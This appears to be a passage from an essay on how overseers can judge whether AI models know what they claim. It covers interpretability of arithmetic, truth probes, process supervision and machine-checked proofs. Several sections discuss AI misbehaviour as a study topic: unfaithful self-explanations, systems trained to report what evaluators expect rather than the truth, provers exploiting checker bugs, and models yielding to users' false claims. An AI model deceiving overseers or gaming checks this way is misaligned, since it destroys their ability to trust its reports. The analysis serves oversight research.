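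The graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and then to one for sums ending in 5. Together the pathways pick out 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

A graph like this is only a hypothesis, because the second network may not work as the original does. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Circuit Tracing* by altering features inside the original model. When they reversed the feature for "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway shut down, the estimate near 92 hardly changed, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added last digits of 9 and 9 instead of 6 and 9. Reversing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit pathway. However, reversing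 "ends in 9" should have given 92 by the same logic, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

The addition-table feature also works in text that contains no explicit sum. When a list of references cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the prediction changed to 1998.

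The method doesn't show how the model recognises that a reference list calls for addition. It also doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each step, which is sometimes the interesting part. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connected the answer "B" to the option labelled B but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The study therefore shows that a model can add in this way, but not how many of its other answers can be explained as clearly.

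### Partial rules and rotating dials

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar patchwork in open models. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their small contributions add up to the right answer, 158. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for correct arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and contrast it with both memorising sums and following one general procedure.

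Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. In three models, the internal state for a number *a* was close to a combination of *a* itself and its position on four dials, which have T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks:

position on dial T = (cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

On this account, the model adds by rotating the dials. Moving nine places on from 6 on the ten-mark dial leads to 5, and moving 59 places on from 36 on the hundred-mark dial leads to 95. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state for a number with the one their formula gave, most of its effect on the answer remained.

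The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could get its input from the dial with ten marks. But Ameisen and colleagues found features that dials don't capture, such as one for sums that begin with 9. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of how models do arithmetic an open problem.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether such rules depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama-3 models the same problems in symbols, in words and as Python code, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. Disabling these neurons severely damaged the models' arithmetic, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. When a model had solved a problem in words or code but got it wrong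 in symbols, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and at least 80% of the failed multiplications. Some of the copied activity may simply have contained the answer, because the experiment included late layers from which a simple classifier can already extract it. The result is therefore better evidence that the same neurons carry the answer in every format than that they compute it in the same way.

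Long sums show where a model's arithmetic can break down. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the small open model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to allow for a carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the hundreds column receives 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity, Φ, with a small error ε and then rounds down:

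carry used by the model = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

They estimate that ε is typically about 0.05 in size. If Φ is 1.51, an error of that size almost never changes the carry. But if the tens digits add to 18 and the units digits to 19, Φ is 1.99, and the formula predicts a wrong carry about 42% of the time. The model's actual errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number.

### Luck or competence

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have answered 95 through competence rather than luck. Features that respond to 6 and 9 produced the last digit, and altering them altered that digit. The model hadn't just memorised this sum, because it uses the same addition-table feature to work out the dates of journals. If the model has beliefs at all, a virtue epistemologist can therefore call its belief that the sum is 95 apt.

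Relying on a collection of partial rules need not mean that a model can't add. A person who adds when asked to multiply gets 2 × 2 right, but she can't multiply, because her method fails for nearly every other pair of numbers. Llama3.1-8B, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, got 98% of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. People also learn the addition table by heart, and we still say they can add.

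The competence has limits. In the simplified picture with two pathways, the rough estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, or the last digit will pick out the wrong number. If the estimate had been 89 instead of 92, the model would have answered 85. In long sums, Qwen3-4B gets some digits right through a mix of competence and luck. When Φ is 1.99 and the model gets the digit right, its ability explains why it came close, but the estimate fell on the correct side of 2 partly by luck.

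### A false account of one's own method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the computation behind the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, while its pathways for adding developed because they helped it produce the right numbers.

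The model's false explanation, that it carried the one, hardly matters for judging its answer to 36 + 59. A process reliabilist judges the process that produced 95, and the explanation came later. The explanation is also a sound argument that the answer is 95, which a user can check for herself. But it is misleading about other sums. Someone who carries properly can add numbers of any length, so an overseer who believed the explanation would see no reason to test the model on long sums with awkward carries.

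A model's explanation can be wrong about the world as well as about the model itself. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) compared what models did with the reasons they gave on two tasks. In the first, models tried to improve the settings of a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer's hardware. The measurements they received showed little about what caused the results, and their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the second, models tuned the settings that control how a neural network trains, and could observe much more. Their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. The 61-point difference between the tasks is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 33 to 91), and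 Chacón Sartori leaves open whether the pattern extends to other tasks.

Chacón Sartori concludes that we should attribute understanding to a model only if its explanation is coherent, fits the facts and is the basis for what it does. That seems a fair standard for understanding why something works, but it is too strict for knowing that it works. A gardener can know that her ferns do better in the shade even if her theory about why is wrong. It would also be a mistake to infer from a correct diagnosis that a model can fix the problem, because, as the tuning task illustrates, it may still be unable to.

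Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a partial mismatch between models' stated reasons and their choices in simpler decisions. They had models choose, for example, between two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other respects, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80% of its new ones, but the model named the attribute that mattered most according to the formula only 61% of the time. Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which also got a fifth of the choices wrong. The models' reasons weren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, the models almost never named it.

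### Recognising a name

A model that can't describe its method might still be able to tell whether it knows an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that partly does this. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't say. They traced this reply to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress these and the model answers. When the researchers activated those other features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

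The same circuit helps explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to activate some of the features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the refusal. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

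The circuit seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which suggests but doesn't guarantee that the model knows a particular fact about the person. This is a limited form of the second-order competence that Sosa requires for reflective knowledge. It would work well for strangers and badly for obscure facts about famous people, so an overseer should test the model on such facts. The explanation is incomplete, since the researchers usually had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

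### Probing for truth

Researchers have also trained probes, or small classifiers, to find an internal state that marks a claim as true, whatever the claim is about. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way training on text could produce such a state. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that separates the two can predict what comes next more accurately. The very small model in the paper first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

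*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for belief-like states: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use in guiding the model's output. These conditions are a good guide to what a probe has to show.

A probe's accuracy is weak evidence on its own that it detects truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, from the fourth layer onwards, probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind. But the probes for layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all negated statements. Perhaps they had learned to detect whether two words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, so that "Paris is not in France" would count as true. Probes for the middle layers handled negation well. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that probes are most accurate in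 the middle layers.

Internal signs of truth are not equally reliable across different kinds of text. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes mostly still worked when the style of language changed, but not with negation or a different collection of texts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested statements that were less and less like a model's training text, and concluded that the internal signs of truth depend on superficial resemblance to that text.

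To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to alter that state and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did in 2024 for simple statements. An accurate probe isn't enough. For example, when Wen and colleagues replaced the digits Qwen3-4B wrote in long sums with a probe's reading of the correct digits, they fixed about 32% of its errors. In those cases the model's internal state contained enough information to recover the correct digit, but the model wrote a different one. If we call the correct digit the model's belief, we have to explain why the model didn't write it.

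### Training a model to report what it believes

Even if a model has beliefs, its developers still have to get it to report them, including beliefs about things the developers can't check. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad kind of training can't be guaranteed to solve it.

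Friedl and colleagues' main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. An honest system that gives its best estimate of the weather could do perfectly in training, but so could one that gives whatever answer its developers would judge correct. As long as the developers judge correctly, both give the same answers and earn the same reward. But the station's wind gauge might jam after training without the developers noticing. On a windy day, the honest system would then report wind if it could infer this from the other instruments, while the second system would report no wind. They prove that if training depends only on feedback about a system's behaviour, it isn't guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

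The proof assumes that the training method doesn't favour one system over another when both would perform optimally under any change in conditions, and that the feedback can't depend directly on facts the developers don't observe. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce the dishonest system. The result wouldn't seem to apply to a training method that favoured honest systems for some reason other than performance, perhaps because they were simpler.

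The theorem doesn't cover methods that use a model's internal states, so it is partly an argument for developing them. But probes have a similar problem. People train them on statements whose truth they can check, and the true ones are also the ones people would judge true, so a probe could learn to detect either truth or what people would judge true. To find out which, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the people judging the answers are mistaken. They could create some by giving the judges a doctored weather report.

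### What each view asks of this evidence

A process reliabilist doesn't need mechanistic evidence for small sums, because a tester can try all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The evidence is more useful for judging how far a model's reliability extends to untested questions. Wen and colleagues' account gives a tester a reason to treat long sums with Φ close to a whole number as a separate process type, and she can decide this before she sees any results. But such evidence is indirect, and an overseer can't assume from shared neurons that one score will do for every format. The largest model that Naganna and colleagues tested relied on shared neurons in all three formats, yet it got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

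To satisfy a virtue epistemologist, researchers have to alter the supposed competence and show that the model's success depends on it. Finding a correct digit inside the model isn't enough, because that digit may have had no effect on the answer. The evidence is even better if the answer changes to the particular wrong one that their explanation predicts, as when 1995 became 1998. Such experiments don't always settle how to divide the credit. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by internally going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so some of the credit belongs to simple association.

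A defender of the safety condition asks whether the model would still have been right if the question had been slightly different. It should be able to add 36 and 58, for example, or add 36 and 59 when the sum is part of a story. Reversing a feature isn't a small change like these, since nothing a user is likely to type would do it. So the model's usual answer can still be safe even though researchers can make it answer 98. But mechanistic evidence can suggest which nearby questions to try, such as long sums with Φ just above or below a whole number. It may also reveal fragile answers directly. In one group of sums, Wen and colleagues pushed the model's internal state towards a neighbouring digit. Where the state was already close to the boundary, a much smaller push changed the output.

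### Why people get credit without it

It may seem unfair to demand any of this from a model when we don't demand it from a child. A teacher will say that a child knows what 36 and 59 add up to without looking inside the child's brain, and the child's account of how she did it may also be wrong.

But the teacher has a lot of indirect evidence. She knows how children learn to add and what mistakes they make, so she can judge fairly well from a dozen well-chosen sums how the child will do on others. If a child can multiply two numbers on paper, the teacher can expect her to manage when the same numbers appear in a simple story. This kind of inference is less safe for a language model, as the scores of 97% and 65% show.

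People also ask for more evidence about living things when the usual assumptions are in doubt. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans failed if he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer, because he was responding to slight movements people made without realising it.

Pfungst found this out by varying the test, without examining the horse's brain, and the same method can often work for a model. Mechanistic evidence is one way to find out whether a model knows something, and a model could know a sum even if nobody had traced how it computed it. So the objection is right about small sums. It is much weaker when an overseer has to certify a model for questions whose answers nobody can check, because she can't score the model's answers to them.

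## A mathematical result: checking the answer, the steps or a formal proof

A pupil who has to simplify 16/64 crosses out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which happens to be right. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who sees only her first answer will think she can simplify fractions, while one who reads her working will see that she can't. When a language model does mathematics, an overseer can likewise check only the answer or read the steps. She can also ask for a formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step.

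### Right answers from faulty steps

A program can easily check final answers against an answer key, but a correct answer can come from faulty steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained several versions of a DeepMind model on school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. Some versions were trained by reinforcement learning with feedback only on their final answers, while others learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Each version produced 96 solutions to every problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model, a second network trained to score solutions. For each version in the table, people then checked the steps in its solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly.

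| Training | How the researchers picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Feedback on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
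| Imitation of worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Out of 1,000 problems, the version in the top row would reach the right answer on 765, and about 150 of those solutions would contain a faulty step. The version in the second row made faulty steps little more than half as often, but a test of final answers would hardly distinguish the two. The exact rates are uncertain because the people reading the solutions often disagreed. Counting only the faults that both readers of a solution saw lowers the rates in the top two rows to 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting those that either reader saw raises them to 31.7% and 18.0%.

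Reward models trained only on final answers still learned something about the steps. Their scores agreed more closely with people's verdicts on the steps than with the answer labels they were trained on. Perhaps sound working is the easiest sign of a right answer to learn. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their set of problems.

Those were school problems and a model from 2022. The evidence is less direct for current models on research-level work. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. But they graded only the final numbers, so their results include no figure for current models comparable to the 19.8% in the table. They chose answers that nobody could guess, which rules out the simplest kind of luck, but a derivation can still skip a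 necessary argument or use an unjustified approximation and end with the right number.

*PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 physics problems that require derivations from models, is partly a response to this. It warns that numerical agreement doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid. The remaining failures it lists include missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and slips in algebra. An answer key will catch most slips in algebra because they usually change the result, but a missing argument may leave the result unchanged.

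Someone who only needs the right number loses nothing if a faulty step led to it. The harm comes with the next problem, as it did for the pupil with her fractions. This is why Uesato and colleagues reported faulty steps separately. A developer can easily filter out wrong answers, but that doesn't remove faulty steps that led to right ones.

### Feedback on steps

People give feedback on steps by reading a solution line by line and marking where it goes wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems to train a reward model built from GPT-4. They deliberately showed people wrong-answer solutions that the current reward model rated highly, because each contained a mistake the model had missed.

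The finished reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, given the steps before it, and multiplied these to score the solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, scores about 0.60. If one of those steps is only 10% likely to be correct, the score drops to about 0.06, even though the other nine are unchanged.

When this reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On more than 200 questions from new exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. In calculus, the model trained on final answers did worse than the vote. The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and feedback on steps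 again gave better results. They judged success by final answers throughout, so these results show that feedback on steps helps to find right answers, but not how often the chosen solutions were sound.

There are two main arguments for supervising steps. The first is that feedback on steps carries more information. If a solution has twenty lines and the only feedback is "wrong", the mistake could be in any of them. The second is that feedback on steps is safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have read and approved. Feedback on answers rewards whatever produces a good-looking result, and Uesato and colleagues mention the worry that a more capable system might get one by manipulating people or the measurements they rely on.

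The argument from information may be weaker than it looks. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can be large in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a twenty-step solution would need 400 times as much data. The theorem also does not address the argument about safety, because it concerns how hard it is to learn to earn a reward, and a model can still be rewarded for a right answer reached through faulty working.

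### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Reasoning that does reflect it is called faithful. The small Anthropic model that added 36 and 59 gave an unfaithful explanation, which described carrying the 1 when the model had not done so. But it produced that explanation after answering. A model that reasons before it answers can use its written steps to reach the answer, because each new token depends on the text so far.

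A researcher can test this by changing a number halfway through a solution and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the model was using that step; otherwise, it got its answer some other way. She can also add a suggested answer to the question and count how often the written reasoning mentions the suggestion in cases where the model switches to it.

Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on this. Writing at length helped Lee's small model correct its mistakes, although that doesn't show that it used every step it wrote. The reasons that Freedman and Toni's models gave often didn't match their choices. When models in Tang and colleagues' tests gave in to a user's false claim, their reasoning often still contained the correct fact, so it revealed what information they had even though their answers contradicted it. None of these experiments involved long mathematical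 derivations, so they are only a rough guide to how far to trust one.

Whether a written solution is faithful to the model's actual reasoning matters a great deal for process certification but not for output certification. If an overseer checks every step and finds each one valid, the conclusion follows from the premises, whatever happened inside the network. But if she infers from fifty sound solutions that the model will solve the next fifty, she is assuming that the model uses the method it wrote down.

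Training on steps could even undermine that assumption. It rewards a model for writing steps that reviewers approve, and a model could learn to write them without relying on them. Reviewers would then see excellent working but could infer little from it about how the model will do on problems they haven't read.

### A proof that a computer can check

Reading every step is also slow and fallible when a proof is new and few people know the subject. The invariant subspace problem is a good example. A subspace is invariant under a transformation if the transformation never moves any of the subspace's points outside it. When a globe turns, its axis is an invariant line and the plane of its equator is an invariant plane. The problem is about Hilbert spaces, where lengths and angles are defined even in infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable,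 infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. "Closed" means that the subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

The invariant subspace problem has a yes-or-no answer, so a coin flip would get it right half the time. Until recently there was no established answer to check against, so mathematicians had to judge the proof. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but within days mathematicians found a gap, and the pair withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo posted another argument for yes. Brownlowe (2023), in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*, described it as a modest-looking paper of 13 pages with a single reference. More than three years later, mathematicians still hadn't confirmed Enflo's argument.

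On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how the proof was found and checked. An internal model found it on 14 November, partly by building on a construction from an OpenAI result of the previous month. The proof constructs an operator as the limit of simpler operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and derives a contradiction from the assumption that this operator has an invariant subspace of the kind in question. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. The company also released a version in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs.

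A Lean proof is a piece of code that a program can compare with the theorem it is supposed to prove. Take the trivial theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". One proof of it is

fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

Here h is any proof of "P and Q". Its first half, h.1, proves P, and its second half, h.2, proves Q. The code puts the halves together in the opposite order. A program called the kernel checks that each half proves what its position requires. If someone had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the kernel would have rejected it, because h.1 proves P where the theorem requires a proof of Q. The proof about invariant subspaces is thousands of lines long, but the kernel checks it in the same way.

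People usually fill in this detail with commands that search for the missing pieces, or they have a language model write the code. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that a proof is trusted because the checker accepts it, whichever tools helped to write it. This checker, the kernel, is small compared with those tools, so experts can study it closely and write other checkers to compare with it.

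This is why the reliability of the prover almost drops out. Suppose that a share v of the proofs a model submits are valid, and that the kernel accepts every valid proof and a share f of the invalid ones. The share of accepted proofs that are valid is then

v / (v + (1 − v)f)

If only one submission in a thousand is valid, but the kernel accepts one invalid proof in a billion, about 99.9999% of the accepted proofs are valid. If the checker accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, only about half would be. So a poor prover is harmless as long as the rate at which the checker accepts invalid proofs is far lower than the rate at which the prover produces valid ones. The generality problem also becomes less pressing. An overseer doesn't have to decide whether the question was about operators or geometry, because she is relying on the kernel, which does the same kind of check on every proof.

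### What people still have to trust

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep applying one rule, halving the number if it is even and tripling it and adding one if it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug in how it handled certain definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes the developers' account.

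Other checkers give some protection, since two programs written independently are unlikely to share a bug. One of them, nanoda, did not have this one. However, Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as noted in the release that fixed this bug (Lean, 2026).

An honest mathematician would rarely encounter such a bug by accident. But training that rewards a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof also rewards it for exploiting any bug it finds. The share f therefore depends on who or what submits the proofs. An overseer doesn't need the prover to be reliable, but still has to consider whether it might be looking for weaknesses in the checker.

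She also has to accept some axioms, the assumptions that a proof starts from. An author who could add axioms freely could assume the theorem itself, but Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. Roughly, they are that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from anything that isn't empty, and that things treated as equivalent can count as equal. Mathematicians use such principles all the time.

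In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three checkers, all of which accepted it. The site also checked all 55,855 definitions and theorems that the proof depends on and found no extra axioms or gaps.

None of this shows that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. A separate document lists the differences. For example, the Lean version obtains the operator as a limit in a weaker sense, and one estimate contains an extra factor of two. These differences concern how to build the operator, so they don't weaken the conclusion that one exists.

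Other differences would have been serious. If the Lean statement had been about Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles may not make sense, the kernel would still have accepted a correct proof, but the result would not have been new, because Enflo and Charles Read had already found such operators in the 1980s. Leaving out the word "closed" would have made the claim false. For any nonzero point v, the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on form an invariant subspace that is too small to be the whole of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Go Check Yourself unfolded the formal definitions and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. When it deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, the proof failed.

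A tool called comparator automates part of this comparison. A person first writes the theorem in a separate file, without a proof. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean software, the tool then guarantees that the submitted proof proves the same statement, uses only axioms the person has permitted, and passes the kernel. Lean's manual reserves this check for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". It adds that the check is meaningful only if the person stated the theorem correctly.

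Sometimes mathematicians have already agreed on the statement to be proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, which at 13 million lines is longer than anyone is going to read. But the theorem is only that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and comparator confirmed that the proof's statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. A person can read that statement in a minute. "This software is secure" would be much harder to formalise, because people would first have to agree on what an attacker can do, and a proof would cover only the attacks they had thought of.

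### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

A reader who learns that three checkers accepted Claude's proof, and that people compared the statements, has an unusually good claim to know the result. A process reliabilist can cite how rarely the checkers accept a bad proof. Her belief also meets the safety condition, since it could not easily have been false when a mistake would have had to get past several programs. An internalist can accept her claim too, because the reader can state her reasons. A virtue epistemologist has to divide the credit among the model, the people who wrote the kernels and those who read the formal statement. The reader's own share is small if she can't read Lean, much as Morris's was when he asked for directions in Chicago.

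Yet she may have no idea why the theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that this understanding matters most. They accept that models can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies racing to solve famous problems are harming the subject. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying these ideas and connecting them with others, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of "true/false" statements will bypass this work, and that rushed announcements will fail to credit the people whose ideas the models used.

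*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians have long used theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In his view, building on machine-checked proofs extends the mathematical toolkit, and understanding is partly a luxury. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that knowing a theorem differs from understanding it, but he thinks they are blaming the wrong party. He argues that universities and journals have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, so it is odd to complain when machines become good at producing results.

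Nguyen is right that people can know a theorem without understanding its proof, and the medallists don't deny it. Their concern is what mathematics is for, and whether an overseer should share it depends on how people will use the result. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always stops can rely on a checked proof without reading it, but a mathematician who wants to know which other operators behave like Claude's needs to understand the construction. One step of the certification also requires such understanding, because only someone who knows the subject will notice that a word like "closed" is missing from the formal statement.

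People can also come to understand a result later. Within days of the invariant subspace result, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough of the construction for human readers. Writing such a walkthrough is much more practical for a five-page argument than for 13 million lines of code.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the model

Most of the work models do has no formal check. Even in physics, a program like Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from certain equations, but not that those equations describe the air flowing over a wing. An overseer usually depends on people to check such work, and they may be less accurate than the model.

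Specialists supplied the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval* and their solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and which none of the five agents solved. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several others wrong, but when they rechecked these with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions showed that Astra's answers were right. With 50 problems and a single run, its 98% score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

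The answer key may still contain mistakes. Chandra and colleagues had a reason to look again where Astra disagreed with the key, but not where the two agreed. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a model and the key could share an error. Other physics tests have similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade leading benchmarks and found broken evaluations.

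In this invented example, a good reviewer checks the answers of an even better model. The model answers 1,000 questions and gets 980 right. The reviewer catches 70% of the errors and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right answers.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 937 | 63 | 1,000 |

Of her 63 rejections, 49 are mistaken, or 78%. She isn't careless, since she judges 95% of the right answers correctly. But there are 49 times as many right answers as wrong ones, so even a small rate of mistakes about them outweighs the errors she catches. If the model is right with probability a, and she catches a share c of its errors and rejects a share r of its right answers, the share of her rejections that are mistaken is

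ra / (ra + c(1 − a))

If the model were right 90% of the time, 39% of her rejections would be mistaken. If it were right more than about 93% of the time, most of her rejections would be mistaken. Her objections become weaker evidence of an error as the model improves, even though she is as good at checking as before.

The value of the review therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer does with the answers she rejects. If she replaces them all with her own, 49 right answers become wrong, and even if she corrects all 14 errors she caught, the number of right answers falls from 980 to 945. If she only sets the rejected answers aside, her review is useful because it lowers the error rate from 2% among all the answers to 0.6% among those she accepts.

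Her verdicts would also make a poor answer key. Scored against them, the model would be 93.7% accurate, and even a perfect model would score only 95%. If an overseer compared two excellent models this way, most of the errors counted against them would be the reviewer's.

The 63 rejected answers need a better check than the first review. If a second reviewer had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, she would reject about 10 of the 14 wrong answers and only two or three of the 49 right ones. When both reviewers rejected an answer, they would be right about 80% of the time. In practice their mistakes probably won't be independent, because an unusual but correct argument may mislead both. If the overseer released every answer the second reviewer accepted, about four of the errors the first reviewer caught would get through.

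Reviewers are more useful if they have to say which step is wrong. Someone who couldn't have solved a problem in a week can often check one disputed line of the solution in an hour. If the line is correct, the overseer can dismiss that objection. If it's wrong, she has a better reason to reject the answer than the reviewer's track record.

She also needs to know the reviewer's rates, which she can estimate by mixing in answers of known quality. She has to choose those answers carefully, because the mistakes that a very accurate model still makes tend to look right, and a reviewer who catches 70% of planted mistakes may catch far fewer of these.

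## An AI that prescribes in Utah: from approving each decision to approving the system

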